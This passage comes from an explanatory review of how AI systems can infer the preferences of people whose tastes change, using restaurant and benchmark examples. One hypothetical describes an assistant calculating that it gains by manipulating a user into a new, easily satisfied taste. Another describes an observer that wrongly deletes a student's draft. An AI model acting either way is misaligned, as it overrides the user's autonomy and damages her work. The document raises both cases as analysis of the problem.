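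Their model also cannot directly express a preference about how one's own preferences change. Bob might accept a change of mind that came from reading good evidence, but not one that came from a feed designed to keep him watching. The central proposal of *Constructive Alignment* is that engineers regulate how a system affects the development of people's preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and the changes rest on good evidence rather than manipulation. This would at least treat the curry cases differently, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

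### Should the later preference count for more?

When an earlier and a later preference conflict, many people feel that the later one should win. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. The later preference comes after more experience.
2. Experience shows people what things are like for them, so it improves their judgement.
3. When two of a person's preferences conflict, the better-informed one should count for more.
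4. An assistant should therefore follow the later preference.

Carroll and colleagues mention a version of this argument as the motive for final reward, though they don't accept it. The argument works quite well for the newcomer who tried the curry, but people can still be wrong after becoming better informed. The restaurant customer who gave up the new dish after one disappointing meal had learned something from it, but still had a one-in-four chance of being wrong about the dish.

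Influence is a problem for premise 2. Conspiracy-minded Bob has watched more videos than natural Bob, but the system chose them, and they may have made his judgement worse. Counting only changes that would have happened without the system would exclude everything a good teacher does, while still including changes that come from advertisers or unlucky friendships. Counting changes that come from accurate information is better, but a system can mislead someone by choosing which true facts to show them. Somebody therefore has to judge how the change came about, rather than rely on which preference is more recent.

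People also adapt to what they have, and may come to prefer something because they chose it. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, this happens most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, so people who are still learning what they like should be especially prone to it. Some of the change may be real learning, since the studies point to learning and inference as well as a need to feel consistent.

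Adaptation is more troubling when people had few options to begin with. *Constructive Alignment* also cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much care they take on and whether they stand up for themselves. Suppose a woman stops wanting a promotion after years of refusals. She has more experience than when she first applied, but she has mostly learned that her employer will say no. Overriding her could be paternalistic, since she may now be content, but an assistant could tell her if the company changes its rules and see whether she becomes interested again. If she does, her loss of interest reflected the obstacle more than her tastes.

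A person can also lose something between the earlier preference and the later one. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If she is just hungry and has learned nothing new about her health or fast food, her later preference isn't better informed, and her earlier one has a special claim because she formed it with this situation in mind. But if her doctor has since told her that the problem is gone, refusing her would be a case of lock-in.

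Defenders of the argument could appeal instead to what a person would want if she knew everything relevant and were calm and impartial. Philosophers call this an ideal observer theory. But nobody is in such a state, so a system can only guess those preferences. The revised argument also no longer supports later preferences in particular, since an ideal observer might agree with the earlier self.

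I would therefore treat a person's later preference as evidence of what she would prefer if she were better informed. This evidence is good when she has tried something for herself and remembers what it was like, but poor when someone else chose what she would experience and stood to gain from the result.

### Giving recent evidence more weight

Engineers usually set this question aside and try to keep up with what people want now. One way of training a language model, called direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to produce the one people preferred. It gives a comparison from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, gave each comparison from time *t* the weight

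γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present. (This γ discounts the past, whereas the γ in a decision process discounts the future.) With γ = 0.95, the newest comparisons count in full, those ten steps older count 60%, and those fifty steps older count 8%. If preferences changed 20 steps ago in a record of 100 steps, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but they carry about 65% of the weight.

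Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected loss for a simplified kind of model. The limit falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. It grows with the square root of the total amount of change.

The weighted method was tested on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. In one test, one answer-scoring program labelled the older comparisons and another, with different standards, labelled the newer ones. In another test, survey opinions shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In the survey test, the weighted method picked the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. Its advantage reached about 20 percentage points in tests where preferences changed suddenly and late, and it did no worse than the other methods when preferences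 stayed the same.

The researchers simulated the drift in all of these tests by switching or blending the sources of the labels, so no person changed their mind. This resembles what happens when a company replaces the people who rate its model's answers, but we learn less from it about one user whose tastes shift. The method also follows every change equally, including Bob's.

Discounting evidence by age gives less weight to old evidence even when it is still good. A user who starts to want longer answers probably still cares about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a program that discounts old evidence more selectively. The program predicts how a user will rate each available answer and keeps a running average of its errors for that user. When an error is larger than usual, the program lowers its confidence only in its estimates for the features involved,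 and tries more answers that would provide information about those features.

The researchers used ratings that 1,500 real people had given to answers from 21 language models, but imposed the preference changes artificially. When the changes were moderate, the program beat one that never explores by 4.0 points and beat programs that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points.

The program reacts so quickly that a slip or a bad mood can set off the same exploration as a real change of taste. Its new average error is 30% of the old average plus 70% of the latest error. If the average for a user is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a single rating that differs from the prediction by 0.6 raises it to 0.45. The exploration continues until better predictions bring the average down.

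### Noticing a change that nobody has announced

A user talking to a chatbot may not rate anything, and may never mention that their preferences have changed. Several tests from 2026 examine how well language models handle this. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a language model simulates the changes by writing histories in which users acquire, modify or drop preferences, and spreads hints of these changes through the users' conversations and behaviour.

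*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million real, timestamped social media events, covering 200 users over 30 days. To protect privacy, however, each "user" is a composite whose history was drawn from the pooled events of about ten people with similar interests. An apparent change of taste could therefore come from combining people who always differed. GPT-5.5 then inferred preferences from the events and wrote the users' biographies and conversations.

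Jiang and colleagues try to separate lasting preferences from passing ones. An explicit sign of interest, such as a like, counts as 1 point, and an implicit sign, such as watching to the end, counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, but a short-term intention needs only 3. The higher thresholds keep a week of looking at beach hotels from counting as a lasting preference for beaches, but they also make a real change of taste look like a passing interest at first.

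*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), released in April and revised in November, is the test most closely linked to measured change in individuals. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. In one example, a user who likes to discuss ideas through Socratic questioning becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong options usually fits the old preference.

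A simulator also generates these changes, but Li and colleagues based their frequency and size on a 13-week study of 160 people. Participants named something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In the simulation, 15% of life events change preferences.

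This is better than inventing the rate, but the rate depends heavily on the threshold. 46% of events changed preferences if a two-point move counts as a change, but only 7% did if the move must be four points. Some of the movement is probably noise, since people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study often changed their answers within days. The participants were also unusual, as 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The study doesn't show that real people's preferences change in the directions the simulator chose.

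Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is less surprising given that Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which removed those with easily guessed answers.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was small (25.1% against 27.9%). When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of that excess comes from questions written by one language model, o3, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% and 24.6% for questions from the other two question-writing models. The main results therefore show that models do poorly with long histories in general, and give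 weaker evidence that they tend to choose outdated preferences in particular.

A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. Li and colleagues gave 200 questions to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, in three versions:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

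The models mainly struggled to work out what the life event implied, rather than to find the evidence, since removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help. Search tools lowered the older models' scores. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but 42.2% when a keyword search picked out ten messages. The search tends to miss a message about a new job when the question is about conversational style, because the message doesn't contain the question's words.

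People usually agree with the intended answers. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. But they were judging what was plausible for a fictional user, and real chief executives may still enjoy Socratic questions.

An assistant that assumed every life event changed a user's preferences would often be wrong, since about five in six of the real events didn't produce a shift of the size Li and colleagues were looking for. HorizonBench doesn't let a model ask the user, but a real assistant could ask the new chief executive whether she still likes to work through questions or now prefers a direct answer. Her reply could be as short as the added sentence that raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points.

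## Telling learning apart from noise, change and influence

An assistant that can't ask questions must rely on behaviour alone, and the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose our newcomer has lunch at the Thai place (A) for four days and then at the Indian place (B) for four days. Her app records A A A A B B B B.

### Four explanations for eight lunches

At least four different stories fit this record:

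- *Discovery.* Her tastes are fixed, and she expects an Indian lunch to be worth about 6 out of 10. Her Thai lunches turn out to be worth 8, 7, 5 and 3. Her average for the Thai place falls to 5.75, so she tries the Indian one and likes it.
- *Changed taste.* A Thai lunch is worth 7 to her until she goes off lemongrass on the fifth day, and 4 after that. An Indian lunch is worth 6 throughout.
- *Satiation.* A Thai lunch is worth 8 when she hasn't had one lately, but each visit takes 0.6 off the next. The fifth in a row would be worth 5.6, so she goes for an Indian lunch, which is always worth 6.
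- *Outside suggestion.* She likes the two places equally and goes wherever the app lists first. The app listed the Thai place for four days and then the Indian one.

In the last story, the app changes where she eats but not what she likes. If the extra visits also made her fonder of Indian food, the app would have influenced her preferences too.

Noise is easier to rule out. If someone chose by tossing a coin, all 256 possible sequences of eight choices would be equally likely, including this one, but only 16 of them have one switch or none. With twenty Thai lunches followed by twenty Indian ones, the chance of so few switches is below one in ten billion. The standard method misses this because it ignores the order of the choices.

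The order doesn't help distinguish the other four explanations. Under each one, as described, the record is certain, so by Bayes' rule the observer's odds among them don't change. Another week of Indian lunches would count a little against satiation but otherwise change nothing. The observer needs a different kind of evidence to tell each pair apart.

| Possible explanations | What would separate them |
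|---|---|
| Discovery or changed taste | Ratings she gives straight after each lunch. If her taste changed, new Thai lunches will rate lower than the early ones did. If she was discovering a fixed taste, old and new ratings will vary around the same average. |
| Discovery or satiation | A few weeks without Thai food. Her appetite for it should return only if she was tired of it. |
| Discovery or suggestion | A randomly shuffled list. If she has discovered that she prefers Indian food, she will choose it wherever it appears. |
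| Changed taste or satiation | Alternating between the two places. Thai food should please her again if she was tired of it, but not if her taste has changed. |
| Changed taste or suggestion | Similar people whose list stayed the same. If they don't switch, the app's list probably made the difference. |
| Satiation or suggestion | A list that keeps the Thai place at the top. She will leave anyway if she is tired of it. |

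These tests can go wrong. A changed taste may change back during the break, and a suggestion may lead her to discover a place she really likes. In that case, shuffling the list would affect her first visit but not her later ones. The comparison with similar people shows only an average effect, because nobody can observe how this woman's tastes would have developed without the app.

### Why complete knowledge of behaviour isn't enough

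Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all their biases and mistakes:

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward R. But a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is compatible with any R, so behaviour can't rule out any reward without assumptions about the planner. Whatever an assistant does, there is therefore some reward it can't rule out under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

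The usual remedy when many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three of the simplest explanations of our newcomer are then useless:

- She wants nothing, and her planner is just a description of what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.
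- She gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these takes barely more code than a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible account, in which she likes Indian food but gives too much weight to first impressions, is longer because it also has to specify where her choices depart from what she wants. Every sensible account also has a reversed version, in which she hates everything we think she likes and consistently fails to avoid it. The reversed version makes the same predictions, and its code needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

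The argument about simplicity is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but they argue that no ordinary language is like this. Their proofs assume a person with a fixed policy, but they note that the result extends to people who learn if the observer includes the person's whole history in the state.

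People do manage to work out what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify. In their example, a contestant in a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, blushes and looks at the floor. Anyone watching concludes that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly, which requires assuming that embarrassment is evidence of what a person wants and not just more behaviour to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They add that a machine needs to apply it with some care, or it may treat preventing embarrassment as its goal.

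Influence is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the app's suggestions have led our newcomer to choose Indian food every day. She may now want Indian food, or she may still want Thai food but be unable to act on that preference because of the app. Both explanations fit all her choices, before and after the app influenced her.

An assistant that is unsure which account is right may even have a reason to manipulate her. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 by her original tastes. The assistant could instead give her a new taste that is very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 1,000 if the new taste counts as hers and 5 if only the original ones count. Even if the assistant assigns only a 1% chance to the new taste counting, the expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so it gives her the new taste.

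### When the observer doesn't know how she learns

A learner's planner includes her starting beliefs and her learning rule, and an observer can easily be wrong about either. To see how much this matters, suppose the observer has somehow ruled out changed tastes, satiation and suggestion. Each lunch is either good or bad, and the observer starts with a uniform prior over how often each place pleases her. Here is what it would infer from A A A A B B B B under four assumptions about how she learns:

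| What the observer assumes | Estimated share of good Thai lunches | Estimated share of good Indian lunches |
|---|---|---|
| She tries each place four times before judging | 50% | 50% |
| She stays after a good lunch and switches after a bad one | 67% | 80% |
| She goes wherever her own estimate is higher, and starts with no opinion | 50% | 72% |
| The same, but she starts as if she had already had four good Thai lunches | 17% | 72% |

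In the last two rows, she breaks ties by going to the place she has visited less. If she starts with no opinion, she leaves the Thai place after four lunches only if the first two were good and the next two were bad. If she starts with a high opinion of it, all four must have been bad. A high opinion formed before the record began therefore lowers the observer's estimate for the Thai place from 50% to 17%.

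The observer could try to infer the learning rule as well. Given that she starts at the Thai place, the rule of trying each place four times makes this record certain, while the other three rules give it a probability of between 1 in 80 and 1 in 12. An observer who began by treating the four rules as equally likely would therefore conclude that she is probably following the four-visit rule, the only one under which her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. The observer could reasonably object that four is a suspiciously convenient number and spread its prior over trial periods of one to ten visits. That divides the four-visit rule's advantage by ten, but the rule is still favoured by about 7 to 1 over the greedy learner who starts with no opinion. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a rule that already contains the behaviour will always fit it well.

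An observer who assumes less about the learning rule avoids some of these mistakes but also learns less. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a low-regret learner whose choices reveal only her best option.

### Modest assumptions about people

The impossibility result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, so a natural response is to make some assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how few are enough in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long things take can work out that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who attributes the delay to impatience may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete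 the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

In their experiment, a neural network had to learn both how simulated people planned and what rewards they sought as they crossed a 14-by-14 grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. They measured success by how much of the person's actual reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred reward.

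| What the observer assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| The person plans fairly well | 86.4% |
| The person's reward is known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Only that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice, as the network can predict behaviour without identifying what the person wants. The other rows are more encouraging, though the network planned imprecisely. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, it achieved about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact method that used the right model.

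A learner doesn't fit these assumptions very well, because she may choose badly at first and the way she chooses changes as she learns. The nearest equivalent is to assume that she *learns* fairly sensibly, and in much the same way in similar tasks. The observer could then watch her play a game for points, where it knows the rewards, and work out her learning rule. If she learns about food in the same way, the observer could use that rule to interpret her choices of lunch.

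### What borderline decisions reveal

It also helps to choose the right decisions to observe. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that a person's preferences can be easier to infer when the person is uncertain. They use the example of a doctor in an emergency room who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *q* be the probability, given the evidence, that the patient is having one. Let *c* be the cost of treating someone who isn't, and 1 − *c* the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The doctor should treat the patient if

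c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q,

which simplifies to q ≥ c. A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 10% chance of a heart attack therefore regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If the tests were always conclusive, *q* would always be 0 or 1. Every competent doctor would make the same decisions, and an observer could never learn how any of them weighed the two mistakes. Borderline cases reveal the threshold. To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, the observer needs about

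log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the observer needs ten times as many.

The method also works for some doctors who decide badly. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the observer can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements and look for the threshold as before. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, it needs further assumptions and needs to see many more decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, *c* may remain undetermined even with unlimited data. The observer also needs to know something about the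 kind of mistake the doctor makes.

The doctor is uncertain about the patient but knows how bad each mistake would be. Our newcomer's choices are harder to interpret this way because she is uncertain about her own tastes. An observer looking for a simple threshold would conclude that Houlding's fruit buyer chose the banana because she expected to enjoy it more than the apple, when she only wanted to find out what it was like. To use the newcomer's borderline choices, the observer would have to know how uncertain she is and how many more lunches she is planning for. Laidlaw and Russell don't model this, since they set out to recover a person's decision rule, not how the person learned it.

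### Asking and experimenting

Most of the tests in the table of explanations require the observer to intervene. An app that can reorder its list at random can separate the effect of the list from that of her tastes much better than one that only observes her choices. An experiment measures the effect of a suggestion, but someone still has to decide whether that effect counts as help or manipulation.

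Asking the person takes less effort. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that puts the preferences it has inferred into words, so the person has something specific to correct. If the app told the newcomer that she seemed to prefer Indian food, she might reply that she was just having a break from Thai, and that one sentence would make satiation the leading explanation. The robot's underlying model cannot represent such an answer, because it assumes the person is noisily optimal with a fixed θ.

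Answering is also behaviour, so the observer must assume something about how answers relate to preferences. People may not know why they switched, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find it hard to judge options in the abstract. Her reply is probably more reliable about what she has just eaten than about what she would like next month.

### How much harm a wrong model does

All these replies leave the observer's model wrong to some degree. Two sets of simulations give quite different impressions of how much this matters.

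Chan and colleagues paired the assistants they had trained for each learning rule with people who followed other rules. Each column of the table is an assistant trained for one kind of learner, and the numbers are again the reward gained or lost compared with having no assistant.

| How the person really chooses | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index |
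|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
| Already knows her tastes | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 |

Among the learners, an assistant that expected the wrong learning rule did harm in 11 of 20 cases. In 16 of the 20, it still did better than an assistant that assumed noisy optimality. The assistant trained for ε-greedy was the safest and helped everyone except the near-perfect Gittins learner. The assistant trained for the Gittins learner was the most dangerous.

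As the bottom row shows, the right model gained 1.46 for a person who already knew her tastes, and four of the five assistants that mistook her for a learner still helped her. But treating a learner as someone who knows her tastes did harm in four cases out of five. If these results carried over to people, an assistant in doubt should usually assume that the person is still learning.

In Giles and Chan's slippery grid, each of the 25 possible rewards had a prior probability of 4%. After watching a learner for 181 episodes, an observer who wrongly assumed that the learner was stationary gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. An observer who mistook a stationary person for a learner did about as badly, so the asymmetry doesn't appear here.

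They then gave the observer the right kind of learning rule with the wrong setting. The setting, λ, determines how the learner judges an action that has consequences several steps later. At λ = 0 she relies on her current estimate of how good the next state is, and at λ = 1 she waits to see the rewards that follow. When her true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. A probability of 20% is five times the prior, but it still leaves 80% on the wrong rewards. The observer did better than one who ignored learning unless the assumed λ was almost as wrong as it could be.

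The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. The biggest is probably the kind of error each introduced. Giles and Chan changed one setting and kept everything else correct, including the learner's starting estimates and how random her choices were. Chan and colleagues swapped in entirely different rules. Someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift remembers only the last reward, while a Gittins learner uses all of them and plans ahead.

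Giles and Chan's observer also had an easier task than Chan and colleagues' assistant. Each hypothesis about the learner's tastes implied exactly what reward she had received at every step, whereas the assistant had to guess whether each pull had produced a reward. The observer only watched, so its mistakes didn't affect what the learner experienced. An assistant that misreads a request sends her to the wrong arm, and what she learns there affects her next request.

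Some of the harm in Chan and colleagues' test may have come from the neural networks rather than the assumption itself. Each network was trained with only one kind of learner and may have behaved erratically when given unfamiliar patterns of requests. An assistant that reasoned explicitly from the same wrong assumption might have done better. Finding out would require testing different learning rules with an observer that only watches, or different values of λ with an assistant that acts.

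### From model error to reward error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask more generally whether the inferred reward will be only slightly wrong if the observer's model of a person is slightly wrong.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, as with steering, a model of a person can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every state and still lead to an enormous error in θ. Their proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer expects, except that if her θ were extremely low, she would be vastly more likely to take the precise actions in the record. Anyone who knew this would infer an extremely low θ from the record, but the observer infers something else. Hong and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities have to match the data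 exactly.

They also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose that, for every action, the logarithm of its probability is a curve in θ with a single peak, and that the curve always bends downwards by at least a certain amount. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / curvature) × divergence,

where the divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real choices, averaged over the states she visits. With a curvature of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.08, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the typical error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

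Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They found a simple navigation task where this plausible condition fails. It may also fail for learners, because the probability of a learner's choices is a sum over all the experiences that could have led to them, and such a sum can have several peaks. The result also assumes that a single θ explains the data best, so it does not address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

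One of their experiments did include a learner. The observer had to infer the position of a landing pad in the game *Lunar Lander* from the behaviour of a partly trained pilot, while assuming that the pilot was nearly perfect. The error in the inferred position rose steadily with the error in the observer's model of the pilot. But this pilot resembles the chess beginner, who knows what she wants and lacks the skill to get it. Each test also used a pilot frozen at one stage of training, so the observer didn't have to follow its progress.

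The researchers repeated the test with data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the observer's model moved from a perfect pilot towards these people's actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers made the better models by mixing in a copy of the behaviour the observer was trying to explain, which nobody has for a person whose tastes are unknown.

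### What a model of a learning person has to specify

To infer a real learner's tastes from her choices, an observer has to know or assume at least five things. One is her *starting beliefs*, which moved the estimate for the Thai place from 50% to 17%. Giles and Chan's observer knows that their simulated learner's estimates all start at zero, but only because they built her that way. In Petriconi and colleagues' simulations, errors in the assumed starting uncertainty mattered less over time, but experience can't correct a learner's beliefs about options she never tries. An observer could ask her what she expects before she tries something.

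It also needs her *learning rule*. Evidence about people's learning rules comes mostly from tasks with points or correct answers, and even there Collins found that standard rules fit poorly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. Their Boltzmann learner eventually estimates every reward perfectly, and they leave more human limitations to future research. Giles and Chan suggest treating the rule as unknown and inferring it from a family of candidates. The lunch example is a reason to exclude rules that could fit any record equally well.

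*Memory* is easy to leave out of a model, because a simulated learner remembers everything unless the programmer makes it forget. If our newcomer forgets her bad Thai lunch and goes back to the restaurant, her tastes will seem to have changed. People do forget how much they enjoyed things, as some of Liu and colleagues' comic readers did, but researchers have much less evidence about how this affects what people choose next.

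The observer must also know how she explores, so that it can tell an experiment from a preference. People explore in very different ways, as Pandya and colleagues' players did. The number of choices she thinks she has left also matters, and the observer often cannot know it. Someone who plans to change jobs next month has little reason to try a new restaurant near work.

Finally, a person's *awareness of being observed* can affect her choices. Ho and colleagues found that people behave differently when they are showing someone else what they want. A customer who knows that the app learns from her orders may avoid a guilty pleasure so that the app doesn't keep recommending it, or order something twice to show that she likes it. She has good reason to do this, since Chan and colleagues found that an assistant can help her more if her requests reveal what she enjoyed. But their simulated people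 follow fixed rules and never adapt to the assistant. A real person may be learning what she likes and how the app responds at the same time, and none of the learning models described so far covers both.
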